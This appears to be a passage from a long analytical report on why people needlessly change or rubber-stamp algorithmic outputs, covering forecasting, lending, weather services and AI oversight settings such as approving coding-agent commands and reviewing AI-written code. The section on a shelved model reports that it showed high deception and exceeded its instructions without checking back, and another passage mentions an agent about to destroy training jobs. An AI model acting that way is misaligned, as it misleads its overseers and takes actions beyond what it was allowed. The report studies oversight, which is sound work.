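Laboratories pay people to label examples and grade models' answers, then train models on the results. The Upwork freelancers who relied less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it did this kind of work. If a laboratory tracks how often annotators accept an AI's suggested labels, those who make needless changes will therefore probably do so mainly to look competent. Annotators will probably change more labels once tracking starts, without becoming more accurate on items whose answers the laboratory already knows. If the laboratory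 pays only for finished items, annotators have more reason to accept suggestions without reading them.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about making sure borderline answers got fair grades or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully to the process.

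Wanting to contribute is different from changing grades for show, which the researchers don't report anyone doing. But if people can visibly contribute only by changing grades, borderline answers are the safest to change, because nobody can easily prove the change wrong. By extrapolation, changes made to training data for show should cluster in borderline items.

### Approving an agent's actions

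An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask its user to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user must then oversee the agent while also getting their own work done. Refusing a command delays that work, and there is usually no colleague to impress by refusing. Rubber-stamping is therefore likely to be much more common than needless refusal, and approval rates are likely to stay high even for dangerous commands.

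The evidence fits this prediction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

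An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was using these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may have been less careful than an engineer at a laboratory because they had no project of their own to protect, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. A plan is easier to understand than a stream of commands, and rejecting it early wastes less work. Users can also shape the result most easily at the planning stage, so the ownership motive could account for some of the rejections. Anthropic's figures can't show how many, but a laboratory could check whether users' revised plans succeed more often than the originals.

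Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* covers millions of interactions between people and agents. A summary by gu-log, *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), reports that Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If staff had intervened mainly for show, they would have had little reason to intervene less as the agent improved, so the fall is weak evidence that many of the earlier interventions had a practical purpose. But it could also mean that staff were paying less attention, or that using AI without much supervision had become a sign of competence.

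Outside Anthropic, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, according to gu-log. They may be watching for trouble instead of routinely approving actions, in which case a falling approval count would be a poor measure of oversight. Inside Anthropic, auto mode is now the default for all use of the coding agent, so staff have fewer actions to approve and have to do more of their oversight when they review plans and finished work.

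### Reviewing AI-written code

Code review is more public than approving an agent's commands, because a reviewer's comments stay beside the code, where teammates and managers can read them. A reviewer who approves everything without comment may seem to have done nothing. If reviewers behave like forecasters who make "calling card" adjustments, the wish to look competent should lead them to make many small requests, such as renaming a variable, that don't change what the program does. Acar and colleagues found that reviewers thought less of an engineer who they believed had used AI, so engineers might also rewrite sound AI-generated code to make it look like their own.

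Research on developers has so far found the opposite problem, which is that reviewers can miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers used shortcuts to oversee coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of parts of a program. They also became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. The study did not measure needless changes.

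The two problems can occur together. A reviewer who doesn't understand a long piece of code can still object to a variable name, and the comment makes the review look more thorough than it was. If this is common, reviewers' comments should be about style more often as code gets longer or less familiar. A laboratory could check its own records for this pattern, though it would have to allow for naming comments that are useful because clear names make code easier to maintain.

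Agents also give people more code to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. If total review time stays the same, reviewers have about 20% less time for each change. Customers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase.

### Judging research when experts disagree

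Tests can show that a program fails, but there is often no comparable test for a research idea. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals that an AI had written in answer to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49% overall, but 68% when the first researcher felt strongly confident. To build a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time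 on these 92 pairs. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time.

The 77% is an estimate because Baig and colleagues often had to combine scores from different people when no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where they could compare a single person's choices. Both figures apply to unusually clear cases.

When experts often disagree, it is hard to detect changes that a reviewer makes only for show. Suppose a research manager suspects that a reviewer is reversing an AI's rankings of pairs of proposals at random, to seem discerning, and asks a second expert to judge the same pairs. The second expert will agree with random choices half the time. If the second expert would agree with a sound reviewer 77% of the time, the manager needs about 20 pairs to have a 5% chance of clearing a random reviewer and an 80% chance of clearing a sound one. If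 that agreement rate is only 53%, the manager needs about 1,700 pairs, and few reviewers will ever judge that many proposals.

Even high agreement would not prove that a reviewer was sincere, because someone who wants to look competent can learn what colleagues like and choose that. A reviewer could also easily justify a change that adds nothing. When Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions, they found that 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Rereading the proposal cannot settle either kind of disagreement. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a colleague could point out.

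Experts might agree more if they had more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. This matches the paper's schedule, which allotted 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion to every 15 proposals.

Knowing how a choice turned out can settle most of the dispute. For *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests judgment in long tasks, human reviewers compared pairs of options after learning the outcome. They agreed with the answer on record in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference. This shows how much easier it is to check a decision once the outcome is known, though not that the reviewers could have predicted it. For many safety proposals, a laboratory will never learn the outcome, either because it won't fund the proposals it rejects or because the danger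 a proposal addresses has not yet arisen.

### Editing risk reports

Before or after releasing a model, a laboratory may publish a report on the dangers it tested for and the safeguards it uses. In the report, staff draw conclusions from the test results, such as "the risk is low". Someone who edits those conclusions can change how readers understand the results without changing any numbers, much as a planner can by attaching a note to a forecast.

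Fear of blame and political aims are likely to matter most in AI laboratories, because regulators, customers and critics read what the company publishes, and it rarely becomes clear whether the text was right. If nothing goes wrong, the risk may have been low or the company may have been lucky. By extrapolation, politically motivated edits are likely to favour one side, for example by softening each unfavourable finding, and to change summaries more than data. Edits made to avoid blame are likely to add warnings that would protect the company later but don't affect what it does. Someone who wants an AI-drafted report to feel like their own would reword it without changing its claims. That last prediction rests on studies of forecasters, not of people editing AI-written text.

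A warning that protects a company from criticism can also be true. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model and its safety tests, OpenAI discusses how "evaluation awareness" limits its results. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. This caveat helps protect OpenAI from accusations of overclaiming, but readers also need it to interpret the results.

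The card also has a public log of changes to its section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Such a log lets outsiders see which direction a company's corrections tend to go. But it starts at publication, so it omits changes to earlier drafts, including any to their conclusions. To detect a political edit, an investigator would need those drafts and the test results the editors had when they made each change.

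### Deciding not to release a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

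Many people see a decision like this, so leaders could gain by showing that they are responsible, but they could also lose customers to a rival. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and as technology companies faced new pressure over how people could abuse their models. The timing is poor evidence of a motive, because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. A company might also find a real problem in a week when safety happened to be in the news.

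To judge whether the stop was justified, outsiders would need to know what "the bar" was and when OpenAI set it. A company that sets its standard after seeing the results can make any model pass or fail. Outsiders would also need GPT-6.1 Astra's results on tests that other models had taken. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* provides a possible baseline. It reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

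In a hypothetical example, GPT-5.6 Sol receives 100 flags, GPT-6 Astra 50 and GPT-6.1 Astra 150. The decision to stop would then be easy to understand. If GPT-6.1 Astra had received only 40, OpenAI would need to justify stopping by pointing to something the simulation missed, such as a more dangerous kind of deception. Outsiders could also ask whether GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI released in November, met the same standard on the same tests. A company that applied a strict standard only when people were watching would make inconsistent decisions across models.

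Outsiders would also want to know whether OpenAI's staff kept using the shelved model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage from public release, with its own testing and monitoring. Jain told reporters that the company wants development to be safe both internally and when it ships a model to users. A model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions could do harm in either setting, so restrictions on internal use would make the stated reason for shelving it more credible.

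All this evidence could show that the stop was justified, but outsiders can infer little about the motives of OpenAI's leaders from a single justified stop. A company that wants to look careful and one that only wants to prevent harm should both stop a model that clearly fails. Their decisions should differ mainly when a model passes but stopping it would look good, or when it fails but hardly anyone would notice its release. Outsiders don't need to know the motive to decide whether they agree with the stop.

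### What needless changes cost

Delaying a safe model usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous one. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and a dangerous release does 100. A laboratory should then hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it holds back 50 models that each have a 2% chance, about 49 of the delays will prove unnecessary. The delays will do 50 units of harm, but they will prevent about one dangerous release, which would have done 100. A laboratory can therefore have good judgment even if most of its delays prove unnecessary. This argument fails if delay is itself dangerous, for example because the model would have helped people fix security flaws.

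Refusing an agent's command does even less harm if the command was safe, but asking people to approve thousands of commands uses up their attention. For a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, assume an invented rate of one dangerous command in 1,000. Among 10,000 requests, users would catch between one and two of the 10 dangerous commands and refuse about 300 safe ones, or about 220 for each dangerous command caught. Those refusals could be worthwhile, given that auto mode once stopped an agent inside Anthropic that was about to destroy training jobs running on hundreds of chips. But at five seconds per request, users would spend about ten hours reading for each dangerous command they caught. If they caught only 5% of dangerous commands, the rate seen late in long sessions, they would spend about 28 hours.

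Empty edits add to this load because someone has to read and answer every needless comment on code or a report. A reviewer who makes ten trivial requests may leave the author less time for the one that matters. The lost time is easy to overlook because each request takes only a minute or two.

Empty changes to training data can also affect the next model. Suppose 90% of annotators sincerely prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of all labels are empty. If the empty labels are random, the recorded preference for A falls to 82%, and the model still learns to prefer A, but less strongly. If they all favour B, perhaps because B is longer and choosing it makes the annotator look thorough, the figure falls to 72%. If only 60% sincerely preferred A, empty labels that all favoured B would reduce the figure to 48%, and the model would learn to prefer the wrong answer. Empty labels that consistently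 favour one answer therefore do the most damage where annotators are divided, which is also where they are hardest to detect.

Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which training on people's responses reinforces the effects of poor oversight. They argue for this view but have not measured the loop in a laboratory. If the loop exists, it would be harder to correct than a needless stop, because a company can release a shelved model later but can't remove empty labels from its training data unless it knows which ones they are.

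## Rules and incentives that reduce needless changes

A rule that stops people from changing an algorithm's output will prevent needless changes, but it will also stop a planner from adjusting a forecast for a promotion the algorithm doesn't know about. An organization therefore has to judge any rule or incentive by whether people make fewer needless changes and whether they still make useful ones. Most of the experiments that measure both used students or online participants, who had no job or department to protect.

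### Asking for a reason

Paul Goodwin tested very mild rules in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). Participants received statistical forecasts of a product's sales. In normal months these forecasts were reliable, so changing them usually made them less accurate. In months with a sales incentive, the forecasts missed the extra sales, so people had good reason to change them.

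Gönül describes four groups in the experiment. The control group had no extra steps. The second group had to say whether they wanted to change a forecast before they could do so. The third also had to enter the amount of the change instead of a new forecast. The fourth had to enter the amount and give a reason.

Asking for a reason cut unnecessary and damaging adjustments from 85% to 35%, according to Fildes and Goodwin, and the median percentage error fell from 10.0% to 3.6%. People made useful adjustments as often as before. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced needless changes. Asking only for the size of the adjustment was less successful, according to the experiment's abstract, but Gönül reports no significant difference between the methods.

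Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people who must give a reason may feel more accountable, think harder or decide that the change isn't worth the trouble. In the earlier model, a planner with no information makes the smallest noticeable change, 20 units, if the private benefit k is greater than the accuracy penalty of 40. If writing a reason takes effort worth 15, k must be greater than 55. The same effort also deters some useful changes, but these are small and losing them does little harm. A planner with no private benefit who expects sales to be x units above the forecast gains 0.1x² by correcting it, which is worth the effort only if x is more than about 12.

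The rule could work less well in a real office than in the laboratory, because a planner who wants to look competent may welcome the chance to write an impressive reason. Its effect also depends on what the organization does with the reasons. Fildes and Goodwin found no company that had sorted its recorded reasons into searchable categories. If planners chose a category, such as "promotion" or "lost customer", and entered the expected effect in units, the company could check whether promotions raised sales by as much as planners had predicted.

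### Limiting the size of changes

Since small adjustments rarely improve forecasts, a company might ban them. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) tested such a ban in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, with 130 business students in Sydney. Each student forecast a product's sales for 41 months, including nine with a promotion and seven with only rumours, such as a sales manager's gut feeling. For one group, the software rejected changes below 31 or 51 units, depending on how erratic the sales were.

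The ban reduced needless changes but also reduced useful ones. Based on the researchers' figures, students under the ban changed about 15% of forecasts in normal months, compared with 21% in a control group. In promotion months, when most changes improved accuracy, the share fell from 76% to about 61%.

Some students got around the ban by making a larger change. In normal months they did this after 35% of rejections, and 93% of the larger changes reduced accuracy. The ban did not improve overall accuracy. The average error against underlying demand, which excludes random variation, was 27.1% with the ban and 23.4% without it. Against actual sales, it was 25.4% with the ban and 25.1% without it.

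Banning small changes can lead a planner who wants to make a visible change to make a bigger one. In the model, a ban on changes below 30 units raises the accuracy penalty for the smallest permitted change from 40 to 90. Planners whose private benefit from a change is between 40 and 90 stop making needless changes, but a planner whose benefit is 100 now changes an output of 1,000 to 1,030 instead of 1,020.

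Advising people against changes worked little better than banning them. When students in another group tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, the software warned them that they would probably make it worse. They went ahead more than three quarters of the time. Their average error against underlying demand was the same as the control group's, and they found their system less acceptable than students under the ban found theirs.

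The opposite limit, which allows small changes and bans large ones, has had better results. In three experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or their own, 32% chose the model. That share rose to 76% when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change half of the forecasts by any amount.

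In a larger experiment, the size of the limit barely affected how many participants chose the model. About 70% chose it whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with 47% when they could not change them. Those with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. People who want ownership would behave this way if they benefited from making any change, however small. But Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar increase when the forecasts came from another person, so the desire for control is not specific to algorithms.

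People also had to be willing to keep using the model after seeing its mistakes. In the last experiment, participants made ten forecasts, learned how accurate they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. People who chose different methods may have differed in other ways. However, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and the groups offered limited adjustment also did better overall.

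A limit on the size of changes reduces the harm from needless changes but not their number. Its main drawback is that it blocks large corrections. Participants had no private information about the students, but a planner who knows that a major customer has left may need to halve a forecast. A company could let planners make small changes freely and require a written reason for larger ones. Neither set of researchers tested this combination, but it would avoid the incentive to exaggerate that the ban creates.

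### Tracking the results of changes

An organization that saves the forecast after each step can calculate FVA for every step and person. Suppose the average percentage error is 40% for the software, 38% after a planner's changes, 39% after a review meeting and 43% after a senior manager's changes. With Gilliland's simple difference, FVA is 2 points for the planner, −1 for the meeting and −4 for the senior manager. Comparing only the software's forecast with the final one would show a 3-point loss and hide the planner's contribution.

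Figures for one person are less reliable. Suppose a planner's changes add no information and improve accuracy half the time. Over 25 changes, the planner has about a one in five chance of improving at least 60% of the forecasts. Over 100 changes, the chance is about 3%. A company that ranks planners each month will therefore often reward people who were only lucky.

Planners can also exploit a badly chosen error measure. Two of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied used software that divided the error by the forecast instead of by actual sales. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 50 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 150 has an error of 33%. A planner judged on this measure has a reason to forecast too high.

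Most of the evidence that tracking stops needless changes is indirect. Feedback alone may not be enough, because the students in Lim and O'Connor's experiment kept changing good forecasts even while the screen showed what they were losing. Tracking may be more useful to managers, who can use it to identify and drop a review step that adds error, though this would be hardest when the step belongs to someone senior.

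### Limits that lead people to change the inputs

People who can't change an algorithm's output directly may change its inputs, as the bank's loan officers did when they could not override a rejection. Berg and colleagues found that officers requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application. About 20% of all ratings were worse than the cut-off, compared with only 13% of final ratings.

The bank's official systems kept only the last rating for each application. One risk management system stored the earlier attempts, but most officers did not know this. The bank checked a random sample of documents, but only after it had made the loans. An officer who lowered the liabilities entered for an applicant therefore risked being caught later, but nothing prevented the change at the time.

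Some patterns could help a bank find manipulation. Defaults were more common when officers requested new ratings quickly, and when they had reduced an applicant's recorded costs or liabilities, which are easier to manipulate than income and assets. More experienced officers requested more ratings, as did officers who had made few loans in recent months. A bank could store every version of an application and, when an officer quickly changes a rejected application, check the documents before approving it. An honest correction would pass this check after a short delay.

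The bank had also increased the pressure to manipulate by tightening the cut-off without lowering officers' performance targets, which left them fewer eligible customers with whom to meet those targets. Managers also ranked every officer at least once a week. Berg and colleagues (2020) estimate that the volume incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, and find that low-performing officers manipulated more toward the end of the year.

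Adding a second reviewer can lead the first employee to exaggerate. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied small business lending in which one loan officer proposed a credit rating and another employee had to approve it. The officers inflated their ratings because of this control, and the reviewers expected the inflation and partly reversed it. If, for example, most officers add two notches and reviewers routinely remove one, an honest officer's client ends up one notch too low, so honest officers also have a reason to exaggerate.

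Public agencies have the same problem. Virginia's pretrial officers used written comments to get around the 15% limit on overrides, and under Kentucky's central scoring, officers may only have shifted their influence to a later report. An organization that limits overrides needs to monitor inputs and comments too, or it may only make the changes harder to see.

### Changing pay and performance reviews

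Incentives that reward altering outputs can undermine even a careful rule. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a company's experiment in which loan officers moved from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. The officers approved 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and default rates rose by 28%. A lender could return to fixed salaries, but it might lose some good loans as well as bad ones. Basing part of officers' pay on later defaults would also discourage manipulation, but it could make them refuse applicants who were worth the risk.

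When people depart from AI advice to look competent, an employer can keep their reliance on AI out of performance reviews. In Almog's study, freelancers relied on AI more, and were more accurate, when the evaluator could not see how often they had switched to its answer. Assuring the evaluator that every candidate had a strong record did not help, so hiding reliance on AI is more promising than asking evaluators not to worry about it. However, Almog tested this in a short image task, and an office manager may find out in other ways who uses AI.

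If the employer deletes its records of how often each employee agrees with the algorithm, nobody can use them to find rubber-stamping. A separate audit team could instead keep the records and tell managers only how accurate each employee's decisions were. Employees would then gain nothing by disagreeing for show.

To reduce changes made out of fear of blame, an employer could promise not to punish people for bad outcomes if they recorded a sensible reason at the time for following the algorithm or departing from it. In the example from McLaughlin and Spiess, a personal penalty of 5 for a bad release against advice lowered the highest risk at which the judge would release someone from 20% to 10%. Halving the penalty would raise this limit to 1/(1 + 4 + 2.5), or about 13%, and removing it would restore the 20% limit.

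The protection has to cover people who override the algorithm as well as those who follow it. If an agency protects only those who follow it, staff have another reason to approve outputs without reading them. Reviewers should also judge the reason for a decision by what the person knew at the time, because a sensible override can still turn out badly. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin similarly advise companies to investigate large forecast errors to improve the process, not to assign blame.

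Protection from discipline could also shelter careless people who learn to write acceptable reasons. An employer can promise not to discipline someone, but can't prevent a lawsuit or a public campaign against them. Judges' behaviour before elections suggests how much public scrutiny can matter, so an employer's protection is likely to work better for a planner than for an elected judge.

### Separating the forecast from the people who gain

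People have less reason to distort a forecast if they don't gain from the result. Fildes and Goodwin cite a survey by Galbraith and Merrill in which more than 60% of respondents said political adjustments had made forecasts less accurate, while only 15% reported an improvement. These are respondents' own assessments, but the gap is large enough to make it worth considering leaving forecasts to people with no stake in the result.

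A company can start by recording the forecast separately from the decision that uses it. In *Seven Ways Finance Can Counter Forecast Bias*, Goodwin defines a forecast as a genuine expectation based on the information available at the time, and treats its consequences as part of the decision. For example, a planner might expect to sell 106 units but recommend stocking 116 because running out would be worse than having some left over. If the company records only 116, nobody can tell whether the planner was optimistic or cautious. About 63% of the forecasters in Fildes and Goodwin's survey said they adjusted forecasts to reflect the relative benefits of being too high or too low. Recording both numbers would let them account for this in the decision without distorting the forecast.

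A company can also give responsibility for the forecast to people outside the departments that gain from it. *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2009) describes a consumer electronics company that set up an independent group to manage its forecasting process. The group managed how departments exchanged information and assumptions instead of simply producing its own forecasts, so sales staff could still contribute what they knew about customers. Forecasts became more accurate after the company redesigned the process.

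Comparing one company before and after a redesign can't show how much of the improvement came from the group's independence, because the company also changed how departments shared information. Oliva and Watson also warn that a new arrangement creates biases of its own. At the beverage company that Protzner studied, accuracy likewise improved, but relations between departments got worse. The pharmaceutical company's central forecasting team seems to have avoided some of this friction by working with local staff on the final forecasts.

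A company could instead combine the departments' forecasts with the software's by a fixed formula. Fildes and Goodwin recommend rules chosen in advance, partly because they leave less room for political interference, but none of the four companies they studied used them. If the software predicts 1,000 units and the sales department predicts 1,200, an equal average gives 1,100. A sales department that wants a final forecast of 1,200 can submit 1,400, so the company also needs to check whether each department's own forecasts are accurate.

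### Fewer edits at the US National Weather Service

The US National Weather Service has reduced editing on a much larger scale. Forecasters at its Weather Prediction Center improve on individual computer models, but by 2014 there was good evidence that they did no better than the best automated forecasts. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, compared the forecasters' predictions of rainfall and maximum temperature with several kinds of computer forecast.

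Over about two decades, human forecasters scored 20–40% better than two American models at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. From 2008 to 2012, they scored 5–15% better than the leading European model. But an automated forecast that combined several models and corrected their usual errors matched the forecasters on rainfall in 2012. A corrected average of many runs of the European model did better than the forecasters at predicting maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead.

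Large edits were again more useful than small ones. Forecasters' small, frequent changes to temperatures reduced error by about 5% compared with an older method of correcting one American model, while rare changes of at least 8°F reduced it by about 15%. These gains depend on the comparison, since better automated forecasts were already available. For example, if the average error is 20 units for an old algorithm, 17 after people edit its forecasts and 16 for a new algorithm, the FVA of their edits is 15% against the old algorithm but −6% against the new one. A company that compares its planners with poor software may give them credit for work that better software would make unnecessary.

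The weather service now uses an automated forecast called the National Blend of Models. For elements such as temperature, the software tracks each model's errors, generally over the past 60 to 120 days. It corrects the model's usual errors, for example by lowering the next forecast from a model that has been running two degrees too warm. It also gives more weight to models that have recently done well. The Blend serves as the service's detailed forecast four to seven days ahead for the contiguous United States, with only minor edits by the Weather Prediction Center in consultation with local offices, according to Manikin and Rudack's 2026 slides, *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*. Local offices still edit the Blend for days 0–3, but the service plans to pursue a national process for those days too.

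This approach prevents many needless edits, including those forecasters would have made to feel that the forecast was theirs, to seem needed or because they believed they could improve it. How many useful edits it prevents is less clear. For example, during the first heat wave of a season, the Blend may still be correcting errors that the models made in late winter and spring, and so raise forecast temperatures that were already high. In one case, the Blend's single-number snowfall forecast was above the 99th percentile of its own range of likely amounts at 777 of 8,309 sites. The developers designed the version scheduled for April 2026 to remove most such inconsistencies. Until software can handle such problems reliably, people need enough authority to correct them.

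### Time saved and skills lost

Reducing needless edits saves staff time, which may be worth more than the improvement in accuracy. At the pharmaceutical company whose review meetings took about 80 hours of managers' time a month, half of the changes that improved accuracy did so by less than 0.37%, according to Goodwin and colleagues. Managers could have spent some of those hours finding out about promotions or large customers. The weather service uses the Blend partly to support its advice to people making decisions about dangerous weather. Novak and colleagues say that part of a forecaster's value is helping users make informed decisions, which their accuracy scores do not measure.

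However, people who rarely change outputs may lose the skill to recognize a bad one. Novak and colleagues cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart's warning that more automation could weaken forecasters' ability to see when to depart from it. Their own results show that skill can also grow, since forecasters' advantage over the European model nearly doubled in about five years. They think this came partly from starting with the best guidance and encouraging changes only when confidence was high. These results predate the present use of the Blend, so they can't show whether skills have declined since.

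The weather service could test for such a decline by asking forecasters to make their own forecasts on randomly chosen days before seeing the Blend. The public would still receive the official forecast. If forecasters became worse at predicting unusual weather over several years, managers would know that occasional edits were not enough practice. Novak and colleagues recommend training forecasters in the strengths and weaknesses of the best guidance and showing them soon after each forecast how accurate it was. Both might help prevent the decline.

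### An audit that includes agreements

An organization that checks only overrides can find needless changes but not rubber-stamping. A better audit would sample cases where staff agreed with the algorithm and cases where they overrode it, and compare both with what happened later.

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year, and staff override the algorithm in 500 of them. Payroll records later show who was eligible. The agency randomly selects 200 overrides and 200 claims where staff agreed with the algorithm, and uses these records to find the right decision for each.

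| Staff decision | Total cases | Cases sampled | Wrong decisions in sample | Estimated wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 500 | 200 | 90 | 225 |
| Agreement | 9,500 | 200 | 12 | 570 |

Since each claim has only two possible decisions, the other 275 overrides corrected mistakes by the algorithm. The algorithm alone would have made 845 mistakes, of which staff corrected 275 and accepted 570. With staff involved, there were 795 mistakes, only 50 fewer. Staff corrected about a third of the algorithm's wrong outputs (h = 275/845) and changed about 2.5% of its right ones (f = 225/9,155).

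If the agency had checked only overrides, it would have learned that slightly more than half were right, but it would have missed a much larger problem, the estimated 570 mistakes that staff accepted. Because that estimate is based on 12 wrong decisions among 200 agreements, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 330 to 970. The true share of correct overrides could also be slightly below half, which would mean that overrides added more mistakes than they fixed. The agency would need a larger sample before changing its rules based on such a small net benefit.

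The audit is more useful if staff have recorded their reasons. Suppose that 100 of the sampled overrides have a specific, checkable reason, such as a missing payslip, and 80 of them are right. The other 100 have a vague reason, such as "professional judgment", and only 30 are right. Across the agency, the overrides with vague reasons would have corrected 75 mistakes and created 175. Stopping them would leave 100 fewer mistakes, and staff could still override for specific reasons.

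Some people who gave vague reasons may have been honestly mistaken, so the agency should not assume they were all acting for show. It can require a checkable reason either way. Staff will probably learn to write more specific reasons once they know the rule, so auditors should check that the reasons are true, for example that a payslip reported missing was in fact missing.

An agency that audits changes to algorithmic recommendations also needs to include edited inputs. If a caseworker edits an applicant's details and then approves the new recommendation, the records will show that the caseworker agreed with the algorithm. The agency could store the original details and separately sample cases that someone edited after seeing a recommendation. Auditors would then compare the original recommendation, the new one and the facts that emerged later.

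Outcomes will be missing in some settings. For bail decisions, a court would need a method like the one Angelova and colleagues used, which depends on near-random assignment of cases. Where that method can't be used, independent experts can review the sampled cases without seeing the algorithm's output or the staff member's decision. Their judgment is a weaker test than an outcome, especially in fields where experts often disagree.

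### Comparing the designs

An organization can combine several of these designs, but each deals better with some motives than with others.

| Design | Motive it mainly addresses | Evidence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a reason for each change | Wish to leave a mark; also overconfidence | In a laboratory experiment, needless changes fell from 85% to 35% and useful ones continued | People may write empty or defensive reasons |
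| Ban small changes | Wish to make a visible change | In a student experiment, needless changes fell, but so did useful ones, and accuracy did not improve | People make larger changes |
| Allow only small changes | Ownership | In three experiments, some control made people more willing to use a model, and a limit on changes kept errors smaller | Blocks large, well-informed corrections |
| Track FVA by person and step | Empty and political changes; also overconfidence | Mostly indirect | Rewards luck and invites people to exploit the error measure |
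| Forbid overrides of a score | Favouritism and private gain | Loan officers changed the inputs instead | Makes tampering harder to see |
| Add a second reviewer | Private gain | Reviewers at a lender partly reversed inflated ratings | People inflate ratings because they expect the reviewer to lower them |
| Stop paying by volume | Private gain | Moving to volume pay raised lending by 31% and default rates by 28% | May reduce useful business |
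| Keep reliance on AI out of performance reviews | Wish to look competent | Freelancers used AI more and were more accurate when evaluators could not see their reliance on it | Managers may miss rubber-stamping |
| Protect people who record sensible reasons | Fear of blame | Theoretical, with indirect support from studies of judges and mock jurors | May shelter careless decisions |
| Put an independent group in charge of forecasting | Political aims | Accuracy improved after one company redesigned its process | Creates new biases and possibly friction |
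| Use the algorithm's output with only minor edits | Ownership and wish to seem needed | Weather forecasters did not beat the best automated forecasts | May weaken skills and let unusual errors through |
| Audit agreements, overrides and changed inputs | Any motive that leads to poor changes or unread approvals | A worked example, not a field test | Takes time and needs reliable outcomes |
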